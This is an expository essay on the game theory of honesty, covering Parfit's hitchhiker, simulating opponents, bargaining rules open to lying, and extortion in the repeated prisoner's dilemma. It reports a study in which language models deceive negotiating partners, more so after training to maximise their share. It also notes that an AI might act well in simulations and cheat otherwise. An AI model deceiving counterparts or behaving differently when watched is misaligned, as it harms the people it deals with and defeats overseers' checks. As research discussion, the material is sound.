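Decision theorists often use a harsher version. In the AI Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the traveller is dying of thirst, and the driver is perfectly selfish and an expert at reading faces. GreaterWrong's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* points out that the driver doesn't have to be infallible. Suppose the traveller values his life at $1,000,000 and the ride costs $1,000. Then being the kind of person who pays is worthwhile if it raises his chance of rescue by more than about one in a thousand.

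### Gauthier and Frank on visible character

In *Morals by agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1986) builds a theory of morality on a similar idea. He responds to Hobbes's "Foole", who asks why anyone should keep an agreement when they would gain by breaking it. Gauthier compares a *straightforward maximiser*, who always does what benefits himself most, with a *constrained maximiser*, who passes up such gains to cooperate fairly with others who would do the same. He argues that constrained maximisers can expect to do better, because others will make agreements with them that they wouldn't make with a straightforward maximiser.

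This doesn't require people to be fully transparent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, nobody claims that humans are, but we predict one another often enough to count as "translucent". Firms and countries may be easier to read than individuals, because they may have to deliberate in public before acting.

A small example shows how well people must be able to read each other. Two strangers can make a deal from which each gains 2 if both keep their word. If only one cheats, he gains 3 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, or they make no deal, neither gains anything. Suppose that two constrained maximisers recognise each other 80% of the time and otherwise make no deal. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, he wrongly trusts him with probability *m*. If half of all strangers are constrained, the average earnings are

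constrained: 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 − 0.5 × *m* × 1 = 0.8 − 0.5*m*

straightforward: 0.5 × *m* × 3 = 1.5*m*.

Constraint gives better results as long as *m* is below 0.4. If only a tenth of strangers are constrained, *m* must be below about 0.13, because there are fewer good partners and more cheats. If nobody else is constrained, constraint can't bring any benefit.

The calculation takes the number of trustworthy people as given. Franssen (1994) criticizes Gauthier for this in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, arguing that his reasoning works only for one person entering a population of simple rule-followers. When two rational people face each other and each is choosing what kind of person to be, both will choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

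In *Passions within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions such as guilt can bind people to their promises. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating keeps his word even when he could cheat safely. Others can partly see this in him, because blushes and tones of voice are hard to fake. His guilt can therefore lose him money on one occasion but earn him more over a lifetime, by attracting partners who would have avoided someone who felt less of it.

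Philosophers disagree about whether keeping the promise is rational when the time comes. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* summarises Gauthier's view that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit disagrees. He imagines a man who takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so that a robber's threats can't move him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is not. This dispute doesn't affect whether honesty is profitable, as long as the traveller actually pays. But if Parfit's argument would persuade the traveller not to pay once he is home, a driver who can foresee this won't give him a lift.

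### Is it enough to seem honest?

Parfit also gives the standard reply to arguments like Gauthier's, which is that it may be best to *appear* trustworthy while remaining never self-denying. Such a person, like Hume's sensible knave, breaks his word only when he can do so in secret. In the example with the strangers, he profits from every constrained maximiser he can fool, and at *m* = 1 he earns 1.5 while they earn 0.3.

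Better prediction weakens this reply, but how much depends on what the predictor can detect. Parfit supposes that cheap and accurate lie detectors might one day make everyone transparent. A lie detector tests whether someone believes what he is saying, and *Predictable Identities*, on the blog Ribbonfarm, describes how self-deception can get around such tests. If the traveller sincerely believes that he will pay, he can pass the test and still change his mind when he gets home. He would have misjudged himself rather than lied, but the driver would still lose her reward.

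To guard against him, she would have to predict his conduct as well as judge his sincerity. If she can work out what he will do on the doorstep, she won't be misled by what he sincerely believes in the desert.

The seeming-honest strategy is therefore poor for a weaker party facing a good predictor, but still good for a stronger party whom the weaker one can't predict. Gauthier's constrained maximisers have to tell what kind of party they are dealing with, and someone who can't has a high *m*.

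Being visibly honest to everyone is also risky. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Peter Danielson favours a strategy he calls reciprocal cooperation. A player who uses it cooperates only with someone who would cooperate if he did and defect if he didn't. A predictor who follows this strategy will therefore cheat people who would cooperate no matter what he did.

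### Paying to predict someone

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) turns the argument into a formal model. One player, the simulator, can pay a cost *c* to learn exactly what the other will do, and then makes her best reply. The other player can't tell whether she has simulated him. The model is motivated by AI systems, because someone with a program's source code may be able to run a copy and watch what it does.

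A follow-up paper has a convenient example. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, imagine that Bob asks Alice to lend him $100,000, with which he can make a profit of $40,000. A robot will act for him. It can split the profit with her or steal her money. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first, the payoffs are:

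| | Bob honours her trust | Bob betrays it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts Bob | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Nobody speaks in this game, but Bob's offer amounts to a promise to share the profit. Without simulation, he would rather take 100 than 20 if the other player trusts him, so she walks away and both get 0.

Suppose that Alice can simulate the robot before deciding. Ideally she would always do so, and Bob would always honour her trust. But if he always did, she could save herself the effort and trust him without simulating, and then he would do better to betray her. In equilibrium, neither can be sure what the other will do.

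Let *s* be the probability that Alice simulates, and suppose that she otherwise trusts him blindly. If Bob honours her trust, he gets 20 either way. If he betrays it, he gets 100 when she hasn't simulated and 0 when she has, because she then walks away. He is indifferent when

100(1 − *s*) = 20,

so Alice simulates 80% of the time. Let *b* be the probability that Bob betrays her. Trusting blindly earns her 20(1 − *b*) − 100*b*, and simulating earns her 20(1 − *b*) − *c*. These are equal when

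*b* = *c*/100.

Bob then earns 20 on average and Alice earns 20 − 1.2*c*. Both do better than the 0 they would get without simulation, as long as *c* is below about 16.7.

| Cost of simulation *c* | Alice simulates | Bob betrays | Alice earns | Bob earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.5% | 19.4 | 20 |
| 2 | 80% | 2% | 17.6 | 20 |
| 10 | 80% | 10% | 8 | 20 |
| 16 | 80% | 16% | 0.8 | 20 |

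Making Bob's robot easier to simulate makes Bob more honest, because even a small risk of betrayal is then enough to keep Alice checking. It doesn't make her check more often. Bob has good reason to make the robot easy enough to simulate that Alice will deal with him at all, but he gains nothing from making it easier than that.

Honesty pays Bob only in a limited sense. He earns 20 whether he honours or betrays the other party's trust, so cheating occasionally leaves him no worse off than always being honest. Either way, he does much better than he would if nobody could predict him.

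The result also holds with other numbers. In the first paper's example, each player gets 25 if trust is honoured, a betrayer gets 150, and simulating takes 7 off the simulator's payoff. The simulator then simulates five times in six, the other player betrays 7% of the time, and their average payoffs are 16.25 and 25 respectively. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, apart from some games with ties, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players whenever lack of trust is the only obstacle and the deduction for simulating is small enough. More exactly, both players must stand to gain if the simulated player could openly commit to a single action.

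The old equilibrium can also remain. If Alice is sure that Bob will betray her, she has no reason to pay to simulate him, so she walks away. Simulation makes cooperation possible, but the players may still fail to reach it.

It also matters which player can predict the other. Here Alice is the better predictor, and Bob is the one who might cheat. If Bob could simulate Alice instead, he would betray her whenever he predicted that she would trust him. She would refuse to deal with him, and neither would gain anything from his ability to predict her. In this model, only the weaker party has a reason to be honest with the other.

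### When prediction does harm

In other games, being predictable is a disadvantage. Kovařík and colleagues describe a game in which two players each pick a whole number from 1 to *N*. If the numbers match, the second player pays 1 to the first. Otherwise, the first pays 1 to the second. The second player therefore wants to be as hard to predict as possible. Likewise, in every *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation never helps the player being simulated.

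Alice's ability to predict Bob reassures her about his honesty in the loan game, but it can hurt them both when he needs to keep a secret. Suppose she invites him to join a business that would earn each of them 100, and he then locks his share behind a four-letter password. She wouldn't try to steal it, because there are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess would send her to jail. But if she could easily simulate him, she would learn the password and take the money. Bob would foresee this and refuse to join, so neither would earn the 100.

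More surprisingly, the simulator can be the one who loses. In another of their examples, she chooses between Up and Down, and he chooses between Left and Right. Her payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for him whatever she does, so without simulation he plays Left and she plays Down, which gives her 2 and him 1. But if he expects her to read his choice, he can play Right. Her best reply is then Up, which gives her 1 and him 2. Her ability to predict him works to his advantage because it lets him commit to Right. The same reversal can occur when two players bargain over how to divide ten. When simulation is free, this outcome becomes an equilibrium alongside the original one, even though she can choose not to simulate.

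All these results assume that simulation is perfectly reliable. In practice, as Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge, the other party might hand over fake source code or change the program afterwards. The simulated program must also be unable to tell a simulation from a real interaction, which may be hard to ensure as AI systems become more capable. If it could tell, it might behave well in simulations and cheat otherwise.

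### Players who leave it to chance

The first model also assumes that Alice can predict the result of any random choice the robot makes. In the follow-up, Kovařík and colleagues drop this assumption. If the robot has a source of randomness that she can't predict, she can learn from simulating it how likely it is to betray her, but not whether it will do so this time.

This destroys the gain in the loan game. Suppose Bob's robot always honours her trust. He could replace it with one that does so 99% of the time, and Alice, having simulated it, would still trust it. He can keep lowering the figure until trusting the robot is worth no more to her than walking away, which happens when

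20*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 0,

or *p* = 5/6, about 83%. With that robot, Bob would earn 33.3 whenever she trusted it, compared with 20 for an honest one. He can ignore what she spent on the simulation, because by then she has already paid it. But a simulation that leads her to a deal worth 0 isn't worth paying for, so she doesn't simulate. They are back in the original game, where she walks away and both get 0.

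Kovařík and colleagues show that this weaker kind of simulation does not make both players better off whenever the simulated player sees the other's move before making his own, assuming that he never picks a response that is needlessly bad for both. Parfit's traveller is in this position because he decides whether to pay after the driver has taken him home. If he could decide by an unpredictable coin toss, he might choose a chance of paying that, on average, barely covered the cost of her trip. The driver would then have no reason to read him if doing so took any effort.

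Cooperation can recover if Alice has a safer way to trust him. Suppose she can route the loan through a more secure bank, so that each of them gets 10 if Bob honours her trust, while betrayal costs her only 25 and gains him 25. Suppose also that the robot can't tell which kind of loan it has received. If Bob makes the robot too unreliable, she will switch to the safer loan, which is worth less to him. He therefore stops at the point where the two loans are equally good for her:

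20*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 25(1 − *p*),

or *p* = 75/85, about 88%. A full loan to such a robot is worth 5.9 to Alice on average, which leaves her something to gain from checking. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually sends this robot but occasionally sends one that always steals. Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes makes the safer loan without looking. At a simulation cost of 2, she earns about 3.4 and he earns about 17.2. They both profit, but she gets much less than the 17.6 she would earn if she could predict him exactly.

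Unpredictability helps both players in the password example, because Bob can safely join the business if he chooses his password at random. This suggests that randomising can also protect an honest party. Better prediction therefore doesn't always help cooperation, because Alice needs to know whether Bob will cheat her, but Bob also needs her to be unable to predict his password.

### Good faith on bad terms

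These arguments show that keeping one's word can leave someone better off than having no deal, but not that the deal will be a good one. The loan game assumes an even split of the 40. If Alice received 38 and Bob 2, then by the same calculation she would simulate 98% of the time and he would betray her with probability *c*/100, as before. He would earn only 2, which is still more than the 0 he would get if she walked away.

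The traveller in the desert is in a similar position. If he values his life at $1,000,000 and the driver can see that he will pay what he promises, he is better off agreeing to any price below $1,000,000 than staying where he is. His trustworthiness gets him home, but it also lets the driver charge him a very high price.

A party can even use a reputation for keeping its word to impose the terms. Parfit imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other perfectly. One has a bomb that could destroy the island, and he becomes someone who always carries out his threats. He threatens to explode the bomb unless the other works for him, and she obeys because she can see that he means it. He has told her only the truth, and he can demand anything that still leaves her life worth living.

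## What does an honest party lose by revealing its preferences?

The traveller in the desert pays a high price because the driver can see how much the ride is worth to him. A truthful answer can do the same harm to someone whose face reveals nothing, depending on what the question was about.

### Questions about the item and questions about oneself

In *Promoting Honesty in Negotiation*, Cramton and Dees (1993) distinguish between deception about the goods, about future actions, and about "settlement preferences", which include a negotiator's reservation price and how urgently she needs a deal. The case for being honest about the goods is much stronger than the case for being honest about preferences.

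If buyers can't believe a seller who says her item is good, they pay only what a bad item is worth, which hurts both the buyers and any seller whose item is good. A seller of good items therefore has reason to make her claims believable. Cramton and Dees suggest she can do this by letting an inspector examine the item or by offering a warranty. Her reputation also helps if buyers later find out whether the item was good.

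By contrast, the buyer rarely finds out whether a claim about a reservation price was true, so most lies about reservation prices carry little risk. If he pays 6, he doesn't later learn that the seller would have taken 2. He may pick up hints, however. A homeowner who has accepted a job in another city and put a deposit on a house there is probably eager to sell, and a rug buyer can ask what the dealer charged other people. A shop can even back such a claim with money, by promising to pay double the difference if it sells the same thing for less within six months.

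A believable statement about quality can benefit both parties by making possible a trade that might not otherwise happen. But if the parties were going to trade anyway, a truthful statement about a reservation price only helps the listener get a larger share.

### One final offer

Suppose both parties know that this week's item is good, so it is worth 10 to the buyer. The seller's cost is now either 2 or 5, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The buyer makes one final offer, and she accepts it if it covers her cost.

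If he asks for her cost and she tells him the truth, he offers exactly that amount. She gains nothing whichever cost she has, while he gains 8 or 5, an average of 6.5.

If she doesn't answer, he can offer either 5 or 2. She would always accept 5, which would earn him 5. She would accept 2 only half the time, which would earn him an average of 8 × ½ = 4. So he offers 5, and she gains 3 whenever her cost is 2.

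Answering truthfully loses the seller an average of 1.5 a week. If the same situation recurs every week with a new cost, her total loss is 15 in present value at a discount factor of 0.9. The buyer could reward her honesty by paying a little more than her cost, but a reward large enough to make up her loss would leave him no better off than if he had never asked. They trade every week whether or not she answers, so her answer creates no extra value for them to share.

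Her silence leaves him believing, correctly, that the two costs are equally likely, so she neither lies to him nor misleads him. This works only if she also stays silent when her cost is 5, since otherwise he could infer from her silence that it is 2. Lying wouldn't earn her any more. If she said "5" when her cost was 2 and he believed her, he would offer 5, as he does when she says nothing. Like Sally with her two tasks, she loses by disclosing what she knows rather than by being honest.

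Silence doesn't always protect her so well. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 75% chance that her cost is 2. Offering 2 earns him 6 on average, which is more than the 5 he would earn from the higher offer, so he offers 2. A low-cost seller gains nothing by keeping quiet, but would gain 3 if she lied and he believed her. A high-cost seller refuses his offer, and they lose a trade worth 5. Telling him her true cost wouldn't help, because a low-cost seller would make the same claim, so he has no reason to believe it. He makes the low offer whenever the probability of a low cost is above 5/8.

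### Sharing the gain by a rule

A buyer who can make one final offer has all the bargaining power, so a seller might hope to lose less by being honest if the two first agreed to divide the gain fairly. The best-known rule for doing so is the *Nash bargaining solution*, which John Nash proposed in 1950. Under this rule, the parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains, measured from what each would have without a deal.

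In the sale, the rule selects the price *p* that maximises (10 − *p*)(*p* − *c*), where *c* is the seller's cost. That price is *p* = (10 + *c*)/2, which splits the gain equally. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out the four conditions from which Nash derived his rule, the only one that meets them all. No other agreement may be better for one party without being worse for the other. Parties in symmetrical positions must get the same. Changing the units of a party's payoff must not change the agreement. If some rejected options turn out to be unavailable, the agreement must stay the same.

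These conditions govern how the rule treats the preferences it receives, but the parties have to report those preferences themselves. A seller with a cost of 2 gets a price of 6 if she reports her cost truthfully, and gains 4. If she says 5, the price is 7.5 and she gains 5.5. If she says 9, she gains 7.5. She does better under this rule than under the buyer's final offer, but she also has a strong reason to lie.

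The parties can manipulate Nash's rule even when everybody knows which outcomes each prefers. *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) considers two people dividing a single good. Each obviously wants as much as possible, but they can still misreport how they feel about risk. A *risk-averse* person would rather have half of the good for certain than toss a coin for all or nothing. Nash's rule gives such a person less, much as a real negotiator might get less if she feared the talks would fail.

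Kıbrıs gives an example in which the European Union and a candidate country negotiate a tariff *t* between 0 and 1. The candidate wants it high and the Union wants it low, and both would accept any tariff rather than abandon the accession. If the candidate doesn't mind risk, its payoff is *t*. If it is risk-averse, its payoff is √*t*. The Union's payoff is either 1 − *t* or √(1 − *t*). Nash's rule then produces these tariffs:

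| | Union reports that it doesn't mind risk | Union reports risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate reports that it doesn't mind risk | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Candidate reports risk aversion | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Whatever the Union reports, the candidate gets a higher tariff by claiming to be indifferent to risk, and the Union likewise gets a lower one by claiming the same. Crawford and Varian show that this holds generally when the parties may report only risk aversion or indifference to risk. Each does best to claim indifference, and they divide the good equally. If both are equally risk-averse, they would also have divided it equally by telling the truth, so lying doesn't change their shares. But if a risk-averse candidate tells the truth while the Union claims indifference, the candidate gets 1/3 of the good instead of 1/2.

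A liar who claims to be indifferent to risk has no obvious reason not to claim to enjoy it. *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) allows both claims. No single lie is then best against every report the other party might make, and many different divisions are equilibria. In the paper's example, the more cautious party gets a third of the goods if both report truthfully, and half if they can lie but may not claim to enjoy risk. If they may claim that too, the more cautious party can get anything from a quarter to a half, and whoever can commit to a claim first chooses the division.

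Lying by both sides doesn't have to end badly. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) studied how people divide several goods when they can lie about which ones they prefer. It found that, under Nash's rule and some others, the equilibria include roughly the outcomes that would result if each person owned half of everything and then traded at market prices. In these outcomes, each person gets something they truly like at least as much as half of everything, since nobody is forced to trade, whereas an honest party facing a liar has no such guarantee.

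### A liar who knows the other's preferences

Armstrong's forum post *Lying in negotiations* shows how badly an honest party can do. Two players, X and Y, have agreed on a rule that chooses an outcome based on their preferences and what each would have without a deal. X reports her preferences truthfully. Y knows them and can lie about his own.

Armstrong calls an outcome *admissible* if the rule would produce it for X and some conceivable partner. Y picks the admissible outcome he likes best and claims to have the preferences of the partner who would have produced it. The rule then produces that outcome. This proof works for any rule of this kind, so by agreeing on a rule, X only determines which outcomes Y can choose from.

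Nash's rule allows only outcomes that leave both players better off than no deal. Suppose the seller honestly reports her cost of 2 but doesn't know that the item is worth 10 to the buyer. He wants to pay only 2.10, so he says it is worth 2.20 to him. The rule sets the price at the midpoint, 2.10, and he gains 7.90 while she gains 0.10. Although they agreed to split the gain equally, she is hardly better off than if he had made her a final offer.

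Some rules give liars no advantage. For example, the players could toss a coin and let the winner decide everything. Y's report then matters only if he wins, in which case he wants to get what he really likes. Armstrong suspects that all rules immune to lying are variants of this one, and they waste much of the possible gain. Suppose X values a crate of apples at 9 and a crate of pears at 1, while Y values them the other way round. Each player gets 5 on average if the winner of a coin toss takes both crates, but 9 if X takes the apples and Y the pears.

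Armstrong therefore considers giving up some gains for a rule that is harder to exploit. A commenter on the post adds that sellers often do this by setting a price without regard to what a particular buyer wants. The other remedies are to study the opponent's code, history or reactions to find out what he really values; to hide one's own preferences; and to bargain with many people at once, so that a liar can't tailor one false report to all of them. Armstrong also notes that people who bargain repeatedly can retaliate against a partner who exploits their ignorance too much, at least by becoming more sceptical.

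A stronger party is in much the same position as Armstrong's liar, because it knows the weaker party's preferences better than the weaker party knows those of the stronger. This makes some of the remedies less useful to the weaker party, which needs them most. It is the worse predictor, so it is less able to find out what its opponent really values. Hiding its preferences works against an opponent who has to ask about them, but not against one who can infer them from past behaviour. The weaker party can still post a fixed price or deal with many partners, since neither requires it to understand its opponent.

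### Why no bargaining procedure solves the problem

Armstrong examines what happens when one party lies under a given rule. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that it is generally impossible to design a rule that removes both parties' reasons to lie without giving up some worthwhile trades.

In their model, one seller has a single object to trade with one buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only the probabilities of the other's possible values. The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in some interval. The intervals overlap, so trade might or might not be worthwhile. Neither party minds risk. Each reports a value to a scheme, which determines whether they trade and what the buyer pays the seller.

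Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no trading scheme can meet all four of these requirements: telling the truth is each party's best choice when the other tells the truth, neither party expects to lose by taking part, no outsider adds money, and the object changes hands whenever it is worth more to the buyer than to the seller.

Suppose, for example, that the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. If all worthwhile trades took place, the total gain would average 2. But a seller with a low cost can pretend that it is higher, so the scheme has to pay her enough to make the truth equally attractive. If every worthwhile trade is to happen, she must therefore gain at least 2 on average. By the same reasoning, so must the buyer. Together they must gain at least 4, but the trades produce only 2, so an outsider would have to supply the rest.

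Ordinary haggling can't avoid the problem. A mediator could ask the parties for their true values and then play the strategies they would have used in equilibrium. Neither party would gain by lying, because a lie would only change the strategy the mediator plays for it, and in equilibrium neither party can gain by changing its own strategy. Economists call this the *revelation principle*, and it extends the proof to every bargaining procedure.

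The best the parties can do in the example is trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 3. They can achieve this in a simple game that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied. Each party writes down a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In equilibrium, a seller with cost *c* asks for 2*c*/3 + 3, and a buyer with value *v* bids 2*v*/3 + 1. They miss about 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones, so the average total gain falls only from 2 to about 1.7.

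A seller whose cost is 3 asks for 5 in this game. The buyer's bids range evenly from 1 to 9, so she trades half the time, at an average price of 6, and gains 1.5 on average. If she revealed her true cost by asking for 3, she would trade three quarters of the time, at an average price of 4.5, and gain 1.125, a quarter less. Both parties would do better if both revealed their true values, earning an average of 1 each instead of 0.84, but either would lose by doing it alone. If traders meet often enough, a quota on their reports can bring them closer to the honest result.

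A seller who asks for 5 isn't lying, because she isn't claiming that her cost is 5. But Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem shows that when people keep their preferences to themselves, some deals that would benefit both sides fail even if nobody says anything false.

The theorem requires the intervals of possible values to overlap. They don't in the earlier example with one final offer, because the seller's cost is never above 5 and the item is always worth 10. Any fixed price between 5 and 10 then produces every worthwhile trade, and nobody has to report anything. A fixed price can also do this when the intervals overlap, if only a few values are possible. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's value is 1 or 4, the buyer's is 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite also assume that a party's wealth doesn't affect what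 the object is worth to it in money. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that two people can sometimes make every worthwhile trade if they want the object more as they become richer.

Even where the theorem applies, fixed prices can work fairly well. Each party either accepts or refuses the price, so neither has a reason to misreport anything. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value, the parties lose at most half of the possible gains. Armstrong's suggestion of dealing with many people also has support. A later version of *Efficient Bilateral Trade* notes that several economists have proved that the losses shrink towards zero as buyers and sellers become numerous.

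People may keep concealing their preferences in bargaining even when they have no incentive to. Parco and Murphy (2012), in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, paid subjects in an experiment a bonus for reaching a deal. When the bonus was large enough, revealing one's true value was the best strategy whatever the other person did, yet the subjects kept shading their bids.

### An experiment on deception and retaliation

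In most of these models, the parties care only about money. Boles, Croson and Murnighan (2000), in *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining*, tested how people behave when real money is at stake and they may find out that their partner has deceived them. In each of 110 pairs of business students, a proposer offered a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepted, they divided it that way. If she refused, the proposer got nothing and she got a small fallback payment. Each pair played four times, with $27, $47, $25 and $13 to divide and fallback payments of $2, $3, $5 and $1.

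Some proposers knew the fallback payment, while others knew only that it was between $1 and $8. Some responders knew the sum, while others knew only that it was between $10 and $50. The responder could send a message before the offer, and the proposer could send one with the offer.

If players care only about money, revealing the fallback payment is expensive for the responder. A proposer dividing $47 who knows that the fallback payment is $3 should offer just over $3, while one who doesn't know should offer $8 to be sure that the responder will accept. In the experiment, proposers who knew the payment offered an average of 41.2% of the sum, those who learned it only afterwards offered 44.4%, and those who never learned it offered 46.6%. Secrecy therefore helped the responders, but much less than the theory predicts, because even informed proposers offered far more than the fallback payment.

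They had good reason to, because responders sometimes refused offers that would have paid them more than the fallback. In the third game, the refused offers averaged $11.68, even though refusing paid only $5. The lowest offer a responder would accept depended on what she considered fair as well as on the money, so proposers couldn't work it out from the fallback payment alone. That uncertainty protects people who reveal their financial position, although a good enough predictor could still work out the least they would accept.

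Proposers and responders each took about 14% of their opportunities to deceive. Proposers told 48 outright lies and used 12 milder deceptions, while responders told 23 lies and misled in vaguer ways 38 times. Both deceived more when the other side didn't know the relevant amount.

After the second game, the researchers told some of the responders how large the first two sums had been, then announced two more games with the same partner, which the students hadn't expected. Responders who had discovered a deception accepted only 36% of the deceivers' next offers, even though these averaged half of the sum. When the deception had stayed hidden, responders accepted about 80%. Refusing cost the responders money too. Those who had discovered a deception earned an average of $6.45 in that game, compared with $11.05 for those who had been deceived without finding out.

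The comparison involves only 11 exposed deceivers, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it suggests that people who discover a lie about someone's private limits will punish it, even at their own expense. In this experiment, they discovered the lie because the researchers told them. In an ordinary negotiation, nobody announces afterwards how much the other side could have paid. Responders in the experiment accepted offers from undiscovered deceivers about as often as offers from truthful proposers.

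### Language models that know the other side's limit

*Used Car Salesbots* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) put language models in a position like that of Armstrong's liar. A buyer and a seller, both run by the same model, bargained over a cheap grocery such as a kilogram of rice. They had up to six rounds, and in each round both named a price and wrote a message. They traded at the midpoint of their two prices as soon as the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. The buyer's reservation price was always above the seller's, so both could always gain from a deal.

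Sometimes both agents knew each other's reservation price, sometimes neither did, and sometimes only one did. The researchers ran 320 trials with each of five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B). GPT-5.2 also rated the honesty of the informed agents from 0 to 4. An outright lie scored 0, a misleading but technically true statement 1, and withholding information without lying 2.

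When only one agent knew both prices, its average honesty score was between 1.01 and 1.26, depending on the model and the role. It got between 28% and 42% of the gain, although it should have taken most of it according to the theory that Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite. Knowing the other's price made an agent do worse, since each agent got between 40% and 60% when neither knew the other's price.

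Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the uninformed agent opened with an ambitious price and the informed agent moved towards it. The informed agent knew its partner could accept much less, which was a strong reason to hold out. It had the information that Armstrong's liar needs but didn't use it.

Lying may still have helped them. The study doesn't compare honest and dishonest agents in the same position, so an honest informed agent might have got even less. Comparing the models doesn't help, because each model played against itself and nearly every trial ended in a deal, so each model's average share had to be close to half however honest it was. The agents also had no memory of earlier bargains, so the study can't show whether a discovered lie would have hurt them later.

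The result changed when the researchers trained another small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own share as either buyer or seller, and tested it against an untrained partner. When the trained buyer knew both prices, it lowered the average price by about 45% of the available gain. A trained seller in the same position raised it by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. With the more effective method, the average price was higher than the item's value to the buyer, so the buyer lost money on average. The trained agents' honesty scores also fell, by 0.35 for buyers and by up to 0.72 for sellers.

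The untrained agents' poor results are therefore weak evidence that an honest party can safely reveal its limit, since a little training made the information valuable. The trained agents may not have needed to lie better to use that information. When the researchers trained one model to play both roles, its messages in a sample negotiation were almost the same bland pleasantries as before training, but it demanded prices beyond the other party's limit.

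## Does the better predictor win the bargain?

Knowing the other side's reservation price is an advantage in information. Foreseeing how the other side will respond is a separate ability, and two well-known results seem to conflict on whether it alone can win a party the larger share when nobody lies and both sides know all the payoffs. In a repeated game, a player who understands how her opponent learns can take three quarters of the gains. In a single round of bargaining over ten dollars, a player who foresees the opponent's move perfectly can end up with one dollar.

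### A strategy that fixes the split

*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) studies a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat indefinitely. In each round, both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player who always defects earns at least 1 a round, so a player's *surplus* is whatever they earn above 1.

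Press and Dyson found that one player can adopt a strategy which guarantees that, in the long run,

(her average − 1) = χ × (his average − 1),

whatever he does. They call χ the extortion factor. If it is 3, her surplus is always three times his. If it is 1, they earn the same, and the familiar strategy of tit for tat, which copies the other's last move, is an example.

To enforce a factor of 3, she only needs to remember the last round and choose her next move at random with the right probabilities:

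| Last round | She earned | He earned | Her surplus minus 3 × his | Chance that she cooperates next | Change in her cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 11/13 | −4/26 |
| Only she cooperated | 0 | 5 | −13 | 1/2 | −13/26 |
| Only he cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7 | 7/26 | +7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is her probability of cooperating next minus her last move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. For instance, after both cooperate, she cooperates again with probability 11/13, so the change is 11/13 − 1 = −4/26.

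Press and Dyson's proof uses determinants, but Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a simpler one. In every row of the table, the change in her cooperation is 1/26 of the value two columns to its left. Her rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever, so over a long game the changes average zero. Her surplus minus three times his must therefore average zero too.

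If he always cooperates, she cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. She then earns (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73 a round, and he earns (7 × 3)/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. Each would earn 3 a round if she always cooperated too.

She does all this without saying anything false, and she could even publish her strategy, since it works whether or not he knows it. But as χ rises, her best possible average only approaches 4.33, while his falls toward 1, which leaves him almost no reason to cooperate.

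### Why a learner gives in

Suppose he ignores her past moves and simply cooperates in some fraction of the rounds. With a factor of 3, they earn:

| He cooperates | He earns | She earns |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| In half the rounds | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| In three quarters | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

Each time he tries cooperating a little more, his own score rises, so he does it again. Press and Dyson call someone who learns like this an "evolutionary" player, one who looks for whatever raises his score without asking why she plays as she does or whether she might change. They simulated such a player with a factor of 5 and varied how he weighed the possible adjustments. In every run he ended up giving her the maximum score, 3.94 against his 1.59, though they didn't prove that this always happens.

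Learning faster or more thoroughly doesn't help him, because she has made full cooperation his most profitable reply. A longer memory doesn't help either. If she reacts only to the last round, he can't predict her next move any better by remembering earlier ones. Press and Dyson prove that for every strategy with a long memory, some strategy with a short one would produce the same average scores against her. This counts against the idea that the party with more memory must have an advantage, at least when two players repeat exactly the same game.

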